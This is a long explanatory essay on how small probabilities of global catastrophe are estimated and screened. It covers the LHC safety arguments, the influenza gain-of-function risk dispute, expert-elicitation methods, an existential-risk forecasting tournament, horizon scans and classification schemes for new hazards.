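Ord and colleagues rightly argue that allowing for mistakes tends to raise a probability that is already close to zero, although it might lower an ordinary probability as easily as raise it. If scientists report one in a billion, almost any probability a reader would give after finding a fatal flaw in their calculation is higher. For the same reason, allowing for mistakes would lower an estimate of 99.9999%.

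Others object that every argument might be flawed, including this one. Ord and colleagues accept this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. For the report that gave one in a billion, the estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even with that much doubt about their method, the estimate falls only tenfold and is still a hundred times the reported figure. The arithmetic is correct, but they assume that one in a million would be the right answer if the method is sound, and that figure depends on the guess for P(X|not A).

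That guess is the weakest part of the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use, but say that even crude estimates can change how people see a risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which concerns risks from AI, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make a guess, but not to trust it to within a factor of a thousand, and the table shows that an error that large can change the answer.

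A flawed safety argument also doesn't make disaster likely. If the argument fails, a reader should use the probability that the remaining evidence supports. Even if the whole argument about strangelets and supernovae were worthless, according to Kent, a disaster at RHIC would still require that stable strange matter exists, that negative strangelets can be stable, and that the collisions can make them. If all three were true, he thinks it plausible that the strangelets would survive and grow. If we invent a probability of 10% for each of the three, the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%, and with 1% for each it is at most one in a million. Most physicists would probably choose lower figures, because they find the theoretical arguments against all three convincing.

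The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Errors of any kind are common but mostly harmless, like Kent's factor of two, while errors fatal to the conclusion are rarer and carry a higher chance of disaster. Multiplying the frequency of all errors by the chance of disaster given a fatal one will overstate the risk. Johnson comes close to this when he uses the 11% error rate in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* to suggest something like a one in ten chance that the LHC assessment is wrong. Most of those errors were slips in individual results and need not have changed any paper's conclusion. He adds that a wrong assessment would not make the LHC dangerous.

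Ord and colleagues reply that the burden of proof falls on the people running the experiment, who should provide an argument that P(X|not A) is low. This is reasonable when a disaster could kill everyone. Placing the burden there supports their conclusion that more analysis was needed, but not a claim that the LHC was probably too dangerous to switch on. The layered argument already provided part of what they asked for, since each layer is a reason to think disaster unlikely if another layer fails.

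### How physicists answered

Michelangelo Mangano objected furiously at the 2008 conference, saying he could apply a one in a thousand chance of error to everything. Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's survival, but he couldn't name another example when a journalist asked for one. The physicist Sean Carroll made a similar objection in Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety*. He wrote that by such reasoning nobody should open a jar of tomato sauce, but people cannot avoid taking extremely improbable risks. The reply about the dropped pencil applies to the sauce but not to the LHC, because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which the LHC might cause a catastrophe.

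The strongest safety arguments don't depend on the theories most likely to be wrong. In a 2008 blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord argued that physicists had built the LHC because they were unsure of their theories, and that they knew relativity and quantum mechanics did not fit together. This is a serious objection to relying on Hawking radiation alone, but a much weaker one to an argument based on cosmic rays and old stars, because nature would have produced the same collisions whatever the correct theory is. Physicists still need some theory to work out whether a fast particle would stop inside a star, but much of that theory is well tested.

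Even physicists can quote a conditional probability misleadingly. Johnson reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in his talk. This was the probability that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible, not the probability that the LHC would destroy the Earth. The figure also assumes that the calculations about white dwarfs are correct, and the chance that they are wrong is vastly higher than 10^-40.

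CERN's public statements became more confident the further they were from the research. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues relied on that paper in their safety review and said that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the result proof. Johnson also cites a CERN official who told a reporter that staff were to say the probability was zero, not very small. But John Ellis, the review's lead author, replied "We deal in probabilities" when Physics World asked him whether physicists should just say there was no chance.

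### Who can check the experts

Johnson's main concern is that the people best able to judge a frontier experiment often have a stake in it. CERN said that half of the world's particle physicists came there for research. Four of the five physicists who wrote its 2008 safety review gave CERN's theory division as their address, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper that the black-hole section relied on. His co-author, Giddings, worked in California but already had an approved visit to CERN planned. In 2010 Ellis said there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter.

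This raises the chance that a mistake in the experiment's favour would go unnoticed, especially in a long argument with many judgement calls, though it doesn't make the physics wrong. Johnson therefore suggests that courts consider the reviewers' interests and the complexity of their reasoning, since simple arguments leave less room for bias. By that standard, the count of cosmic-ray collisions is strong evidence, because an outsider can check the multiplication in a few minutes. With the white dwarf analysis, an outsider has to take much more on trust. Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about risk in their own experiments with what they say about risk elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, warned that financial experts had conflicts of interest and overlooked unlikely disasters, but was willing to rely on experts about the LHC.

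### What makes a safety argument stronger

Ord and colleagues think that a few precautions could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. One is to test predictions that the same theory makes about ordinary events. Data from RHIC later provided such a test for strangelets. Ellis and colleagues report that the mixture of particles from its collisions matched a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would be as unlikely to form there as an ice cube. The same model implies that strangelets are even less likely at the LHC. This matters because the earlier argument about supernovae becomes much weaker at higher energies. For the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, Dar and colleagues' method would show only that the probability is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and they recommended further work.

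Independent replication is the most effective check on calculations, and separate lines of reasoning protect against a wrong theory or model. Replication is more useful when the second team does not simply copy the first team's assumptions. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. It used an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and considered ways they could form in space that earlier researchers had not.

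The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a more adversarial check in 2000. One team tries to assess the danger objectively while another tries to show that the experiment is dangerous, and they criticise each other's work over several rounds. Something like this happened informally in 2008, when the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a black-hole disaster at the LHC could not be ruled out. Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks, when the LHC was about to start, but Johnson says they did not address all of Plaga's points. Kent wanted the public to agree first on how much risk to accept, and experts with no stake in the experiment to then join such debates well before it began.

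## How well do models and experts estimate very small probabilities?

Physicists could put limits on the danger from colliders because similar collisions had already occurred in nature in vast numbers. Most other candidates have no such natural experiment, so analysts build simplified models or ask experts. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard. Of the 66 sources they counted, 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

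They rated ten methods for rigour (how well a method uses the little evidence there is), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the results help people choose and defend a policy). These are their ratings of the main methods:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
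| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

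The ratings are informal and are themselves a kind of expert opinion. Large scientific models received the highest ratings, but few were designed to study catastrophes. An extreme result from a climate model may be a real warning or a sign that the model has broken down. Beard and colleagues also complain that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic.

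Seth Baum, a risk analyst, replied to the review in a paper that his institute presents in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm above the threshold, given the event)

If there were a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and such a war had a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people, the yearly probability of a global catastrophe from nuclear war would be 0.1%. Historians and missile experts may be able to help estimate the chance of war. The chance that a war would kill more than a billion people depends on smoke, harvests, trade and how well survivors cope, so estimating it takes quite different expertise.

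Baum also found that the methods that are easiest to use tend to give the worst results, so better estimates will generally take more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but thought that researchers could easily improve both the methods' ease of use and their results. Some improvements take very little effort, such as writing down the reasoning behind a published probability and saying how unsure one is about it. Beard and colleagues suspect that many people don't do this because they fear looking mistaken or less credible.

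### Chains of events and shared causes

An event that has never happened may be the last step in a chain whose earlier steps have all happened before. An analyst can then estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities together. Martin Hellman used four such probabilities to estimate the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. His arithmetic was clear, but his inputs were not neutral because, according to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

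When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the hard part is making each probability conditional on the steps before it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying these gives 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. He later acknowledged that this was far too low. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has some strength that will help him through the sixth, so 50% was too low for the later stages.

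A fault tree extends the method to disasters that can happen in several ways. Engineers start with the disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the disaster, and add the probabilities when any one failure would be enough, though adding is accurate only when the probabilities are small.

Hansson uses two safety valves to show how an estimate can go wrong. An accident happens only if both fail, and experience shows that each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. (Hansson prints 1 in 25,000, an example of the calculation errors discussed earlier.) But the failures may not be independent, because the same careless mechanic may service both valves or the same fire may disable them.

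Suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both:

- shared cause: 1/10 × 1/500, or 1 in 5,000;
- separate causes: (9/10 × 1/500)², or about 1 in 309,000.

The total is about 1 in 4,900, roughly 50 times the figure that assumes independence. Adding a third valve would hardly help if the shared cause disables all three. The risk would stay near 1 in 5,000, although a calculation that assumes independence would put it at 1 in 125 million. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards can therefore get an extremely small number that depends almost entirely on the assumption that no shared cause affects them all.

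Bayesian networks handle failures with a shared cause better than fault trees do. For example, poor maintenance can be a separate item that raises the probability of failure in each of two valves. But the analyst needs a probability for every such link, and when there is little evidence, the answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting guesses. As of 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no one who had applied the method directly to existential risk.

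Hansson adds that nobody can list every chain of events that could lead to an accident in a complex system, so a fault tree cannot give the total risk. He still thinks fault trees are a good way to find a system's weak points. An engineer who learns that one mechanic services both valves can fix that without knowing the probability of an accident.

### The dispute over engineered influenza

Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a risk estimate that multiplied the yearly chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection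 then spreads widely.

They based the first step on American records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year, and the second on estimates from epidemic models, which ranged from 5% to 60%. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did this work. They put the death toll at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. But they stated that 24% to 38% of seven billion people would catch the virus and 1% to 60% of those would die, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Even if 38% of the world caught the virus, it would have to kill at least 38% of those infected to cause a billion deaths.

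Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same two steps and concluded that an infection that spread beyond his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. At the low ends of the two ranges, the estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2%, from 4 infections of any kind | 0.014%, from no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, with 10 staff | 14-fold |
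| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divided by 10 | 10-fold |
| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5-fold |
| Less virus shed by treated workers | No adjustment | Divided by 100 | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divided by 100 | 100-fold |
| Poorer spread of ferret-adapted virus | No adjustment | Divided by 2 | 2-fold |
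| Chance of an infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 2.5 in a trillion | about 40 million-fold |

The first four rows account for a factor of about 2,000, and the next three for a factor of 20,000. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) also points out the first gap. Only a 14-fold difference comes from how the two sides read the accident records. Almost all the rest comes from Fouchier's assumptions about his safeguards.

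Evidence supported some of those assumptions. The figures for vaccines and drugs came from medical studies, and Fouchier reasoned that a quarantined worker would meet at most one person, whereas an ordinary adult meets about 100 over five days. But he admitted that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped, and assumed a factor of at least ten.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that factor arbitrary, along with the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated from clinical data that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also thought Fouchier was counting some protection twice, because many workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. The absence of viral infections was also weaker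 evidence than he supposed, because by the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without one are compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, not far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's own figure of 0.2%.

Their best argument is that a single failure can defeat several safeguards at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The laboratory's sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine rules would not have protected people who received the material. Similarly, a worker whose exposure goes unnoticed gets neither drugs nor quarantine. In Fouchier's model, those two measures together cut the risk 500-fold. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would cut it only about tenfold.

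Fouchier was right that general accident records are a poor guide to an unusually secure laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed reasons why their figures might be too high. Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe, because it depends on every safeguard working almost independently of the others, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in his argument is far greater than one in billions. Both sides also had a position to defend, since Fouchier had funding to do this research and Lipsitch had already published arguments against it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to carry out the assessment.

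### How analysts combine expert opinions

Averaging many people's judgements can cancel out individual errors if the errors are independent, which is doubtful in a small field whose members attend the same conferences. Averages can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone will build a superintelligent machine at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

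The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds a structured exchange of reasons. Each expert answers the questions privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and asks those with extreme answers to justify them. The experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a famous expert to dominate. But participants may move towards the middle to avoid causing trouble, and the process won't remove a bias that the whole group shares. In a newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue directly with each other and don't have to seek consensus, but their final estimates are still anonymous.

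Careful questioning can change experts' judgements considerably, as in an unpublished exercise by David Manheim that Beard and colleagues describe. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why no disease could do the same, and then had the experts work out what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one still thought it impossible, and that expert now gave a reason, that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Other people can examine that claim, so it is more useful than a flat denial. But an interviewer who argues with experts may also push their estimates up.

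Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Experts first give answers, usually as ranges, to test questions whose true answers the analyst knows or can soon find out. An expert gets more weight if, for example, their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time and are reasonably narrow. Several studies have found that this weighting performs better than a simple average of the experts' answers.

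It is hard to find questions that test how well people forecast catastrophes. An expert on vaccines may be reliable about last year's infection rates but no better than others at judging whether a disease could kill a billion people. Scoring people on the rare events themselves doesn't work either. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.00000001. One forecast is 100 times the other, but the difference in their penalties is negligible compared with the penalties on ordinary questions. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 similar questions without a single disaster to provide clear evidence against the 1% forecast. Only a disaster would count against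 the lower forecast, and if the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get round these problems was an online tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or two, and 80 experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

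A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, would die within five years, which is close to the threshold of a billion. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The medians come mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
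|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics. Another engaged less than intended, partly because feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. A third suspected that team loyalty made people stubborn. The disagreement may also have causes that aren't specific to any one risk. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, although the technical evidence about the three has little in common.

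The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Estimates even disagree about how the risks rank. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord, whose figures cover all existential catastrophes, had rated engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause one.

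The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals neither could beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Such rules do well when many of the questions are about unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

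The experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI. AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

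This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less weight, if those estimates depended on slow progress. It is not evidence that the experts' estimates were right, since someone can correctly predict fast progress and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. Across the whole tournament, the organisers found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Any further test of whether the better forecasters agree about extinction risk must wait until at least 2030, when the next large set of questions comes due.

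### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning will kill someone, then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

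The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which had the larger effect. The examples probably mattered more. People tend to overestimate risks written as "1 in X", so that format alone might not have lowered the answers so much. But people seldom see percentages below 1% in daily life, so a blank followed by a percent sign may lead them to answer at least 1.

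Respondents may also answer 5% when they mean that they don't know. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to give Yellowstone less than a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Geologists' estimates imply a chance of about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. A survey of people who reasoned this way would produce a consistent but useless median.

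An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a bias a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey could still change an estimate 750-fold. Newer work on question formats has not settled the matter. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast ordinary quantities by giving either the probability of a stated value or the value for a stated probability. The second format was more reliable, but the experiment did not cover probabilities below 1%. In 2025 the institute listed better methods for forecasting such small probabilities among its forthcoming work.

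### Whether to use the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate them, no established theory from which to derive them, and no way to measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events this rare. They think these probabilities are personal guesses that look more scientific than they are. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for risk analysts' wider habit of behaving as if they were at a roulette table when their situation is more like entering an unexplored jungle. This habit can make them and the people they advise feel in control when they are not. titotal also thinks estimates of extinction risk from AI confuse more than they clarify, and cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of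 extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) makes this argument against the writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who would accept many false alarms to warn of disasters that could bring down whole systems. It is unclear how they could justify such extreme caution without an unspoken judgement of how likely the disasters are. A government that pays for asteroid searches but not for defences against hostile aliens has made such a judgement, and critics could challenge it more easily if it were written down. The paper also concedes that it is unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve judgements about very rare events.

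The reply defends stating one's assumptions well, but it is less convincing as a defence of precise figures. Someone can believe that asteroids are a greater danger than aliens without being able to defend 0.38% over 0.038%. Baum also argues that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of a catastrophe. If a precaution is cheap and useful for other reasons, they can adopt it without knowing the probability. The probability matters more when they have to choose between expensive options, or when, as with the influenza experiments, a precaution means giving up research that might save lives.

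In those cases it often helps to ask how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. For example, a precaution might cost a billion dollars and halve the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. If a government will pay a million dollars to save one life, the precaution is worth its price when the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 500,000. Officials could be very unsure of the probability and still agree on whether it is above that level. They could not do so from the survey of college graduates, because 5% and 1 in 15 million are far from that level on opposite sides.

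## How are new hazards found and screened?

Before anyone can estimate the risk from a new hazard, somebody has to think of it, and somebody has to decide that it deserves a full assessment. These two jobs need different methods. The search for candidates should be wide, because a foolish suggestion does little harm at that stage. Filtering them then requires a quick rule that removes most of them. Even a perfect filter would have missed CFCs before 1974, because nobody had proposed them as a danger to the ozone layer.

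### How a horizon scan works

A horizon scan is a systematic search for emerging developments that may matter later. The Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run one for nature conservation every year since 2009. They started after conservationists had missed an issue they might have foreseen, according to The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, applied the same method to biotechnology, with 27 participants from Britain and the United States:

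1. Each participant submitted short summaries of two to five issues, after asking colleagues for ideas. The organisers wanted issues of medium breadth. Research that could help or harm people was too broad a topic, and a single symposium about it was too narrow. After they had merged duplicates, 70 issues remained.
2. Participants privately gave each issue a score from 1 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and possible effect on society over the next 20 years or so. They also recorded whether they had heard of it before.
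3. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers subtracted each person's average from that person's scores and divided by the standard deviation. They ranked the issues by the adjusted scores and let participants rescue any they still wanted to discuss. This left 34.
4. Two or three people looked into each of these issues. They were generally not experts on it and had not proposed it.
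5. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed every issue and then scored it again in private. The 20 with the highest scores, after a few adjustments, became the final list.

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents, who cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The researchers also secretly appointed two "devil's advocates" to propose more speculative issues. Four of the advocates' nine issues reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74. Nine is a small sample, but the result suggests that experts will take unusual ideas seriously if someone is assigned to raise them.

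The discussion also seems to have affected which issues were chosen. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's minds. But some of the change may have occurred because 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so a different group did the second scoring.

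The final list also depends on who takes part. In the first round of the 2017 scan, the experts' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.15, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Wintle and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but it shows only that the experts clearly agreed more than they would by chance. Another 27 experts might have produced quite a different list. The 2020 list did differ a great deal from the 2017 one, but the organisers had also widened the definition of bioengineering, and three years of new research had appeared.

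### Whether the scans found mirror organisms

Mirror organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in known life. Neither bioengineering article mentions them. Somebody may still have suggested them, because the articles describe few of the issues that did not make the final 20.

The 2017 scan came close to the later worry about mirror bacteria, a large part of which is their freedom from natural enemies. One of the scan's 20 issues was altering a microbe's genetic code so that natural viruses can no longer attack it. Wintle and colleagues warned that this might create "invulnerable microbes that could grow unchecked in natural ecosystems", although engineers could also make such cells depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in the wild.

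The scan's rules made it hard for mirror organisms to get further. Participants left out some issues as too improbable, too scientifically challenging or too far off, such as xenobiology, the attempt to build life with an unfamiliar chemistry, which would clearly include mirror organisms. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that such issues can make good subjects for a horizon scan for these same reasons, and suggest a separate process for them. Participants also left out extreme risks from small malicious groups, because bioengineers already discussed them widely. An issue could therefore be excluded for being too strange or too familiar, neither of which is evidence that it is harmless. Most of the remaining issues, such as changes in patent ownership and access to genetic databases, had no obvious connection with mass death.

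Mirror life did appear in a later scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, as one of 15 issues that a panel chose in September 2025. Biologists had already published their warning by then, so the scan brought a known hazard to a new audience.

### How often scanned issues prove important

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 issues from the first conservation scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 (73%) therefore had at least moderate effects. Kemp and colleagues add that conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing of invasive species about six years before the public took notice.

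This is a good record for an inexpensive exercise, but the only errors it includes are false alarms, the three issues that never emerged. To count misses, the reviewers would also have needed a list of developments that mattered to conservation in those ten years but did not appear in the 2009 scan. The reviewers, several of whom had also run the scan, judged its success by coverage in journals and the news media, so an issue could count as having a widespread effect without harming anybody.

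A scan can also identify the right subject but examine only a small part of it. The 2016 conservation scan included artificial superintelligence. Looking back a decade later, Sutherland and colleagues discuss whether AI will move conservation money towards large organisations and reduce people's skills in the field. These are sensible questions for conservationists, but they don't address whether a superintelligent system could kill people. A scan for global catastrophes would need participants who were looking for them. Kemp and colleagues list a scan devoted to catastrophic risks as a possible next step.

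### The German council's six classes

A successful scan produces far more candidates than anyone can assess, so they must be filtered. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) proposed an early scheme for global risks in *World in Transition* (1998). The scheme puts each risk into a class and then chooses a strategy for that class. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed the scheme further in *Prometheus unbound* (1999) and in a 2002 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

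They rate a risk on eight criteria: probability, extent of damage, how uncertain both are, geographical spread, persistence, reversibility, the delay before harm appears, and the potential to mobilise public opposition. An extreme rating on one or more criteria decides the class. The classes take their names from Greek mythology:

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
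| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | Both fairly well known | Failure of a large dam |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Damage fairly well known | Earthquake |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain, perhaps high | | Sudden, self-reinforcing climate change |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain | Widespread, persistent and hard to reverse | Long-lasting organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change |
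| Medusa | Low | Low | Great public concern | Electromagnetic fields |

*A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?*, a summary of the scheme, reports that Klinke and Renn recommend ordinary risk management for the first two classes, with more precaution for Cyclops. They recommend precaution for Pythia and Pandora's box, and public discussion for Cassandra and Medusa.

The scheme's main advantage for new hazards is that an analyst who can't estimate a probability can still put the hazard in the Pythia or Pandora class, and that choice affects policy. However, the scheme has no fixed threshold for deaths, so a risk in either class may be far too small to cause a global catastrophe.

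The Medusa class is for hazards that frighten many people but, on the available evidence, do little harm. It lets a government respond to public concern without treating the hazard as a serious danger. The class is easy to misuse. A hazard belongs there only if researchers have looked for harm and found little, and they may not have looked yet if the technology is new. Without that evidence, an official who finds the critics irritating could call the technology a Medusa, while the critics call it a Pandora's box.

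### Chemicals with unknown effects

Chemists have a harder version of this problem, because companies and governments have registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for production and use. Nobody can test them all for every possible effect. Linn Persson and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, looked for the features that would let a chemical threaten the whole planet before anyone noticed. Matthew MacLeod and colleagues developed the idea in 2014 in *Identifying Chemicals That Are Planetary Boundary Threats*. A chemical is such a threat if it meets three conditions:

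- it has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital process of the Earth system;
- nobody discovers the effect until it is a global problem;
- the effect is not readily reversible.

Chemists can't check the first condition in advance, since the effect is unknown by definition. But they can often judge the other two from how long a chemical lasts and how far it travels. A long-lasting gas that mixes through the atmosphere will already be everywhere by the time anyone finds out what it does, and it will stay there after production stops.

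The more slowly a chemical breaks down, the more of it builds up in the environment. If industry releases a steady R tonnes a year of a chemical with a half-life of h years, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at R × h ÷ 0.69. For 1,000 tonnes a year, that is about 240 tonnes if the half-life is two months and about 72,000 tonnes if it is 50 years. Half of the 72,000 tonnes would remain 50 years after the last release.

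The law already uses such properties, but usually together with evidence of harm. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, a half-life of more than two months in water is one sign that a chemical is persistent, and a half-life of more than two days in air is one sign that it can travel far. A government that proposes a chemical for control must also provide evidence that the chemical may cause damage. European Union law goes further and treats chemicals that are both very persistent and very prone to build up in living things as substances of very high concern, even without evidence that they are toxic.

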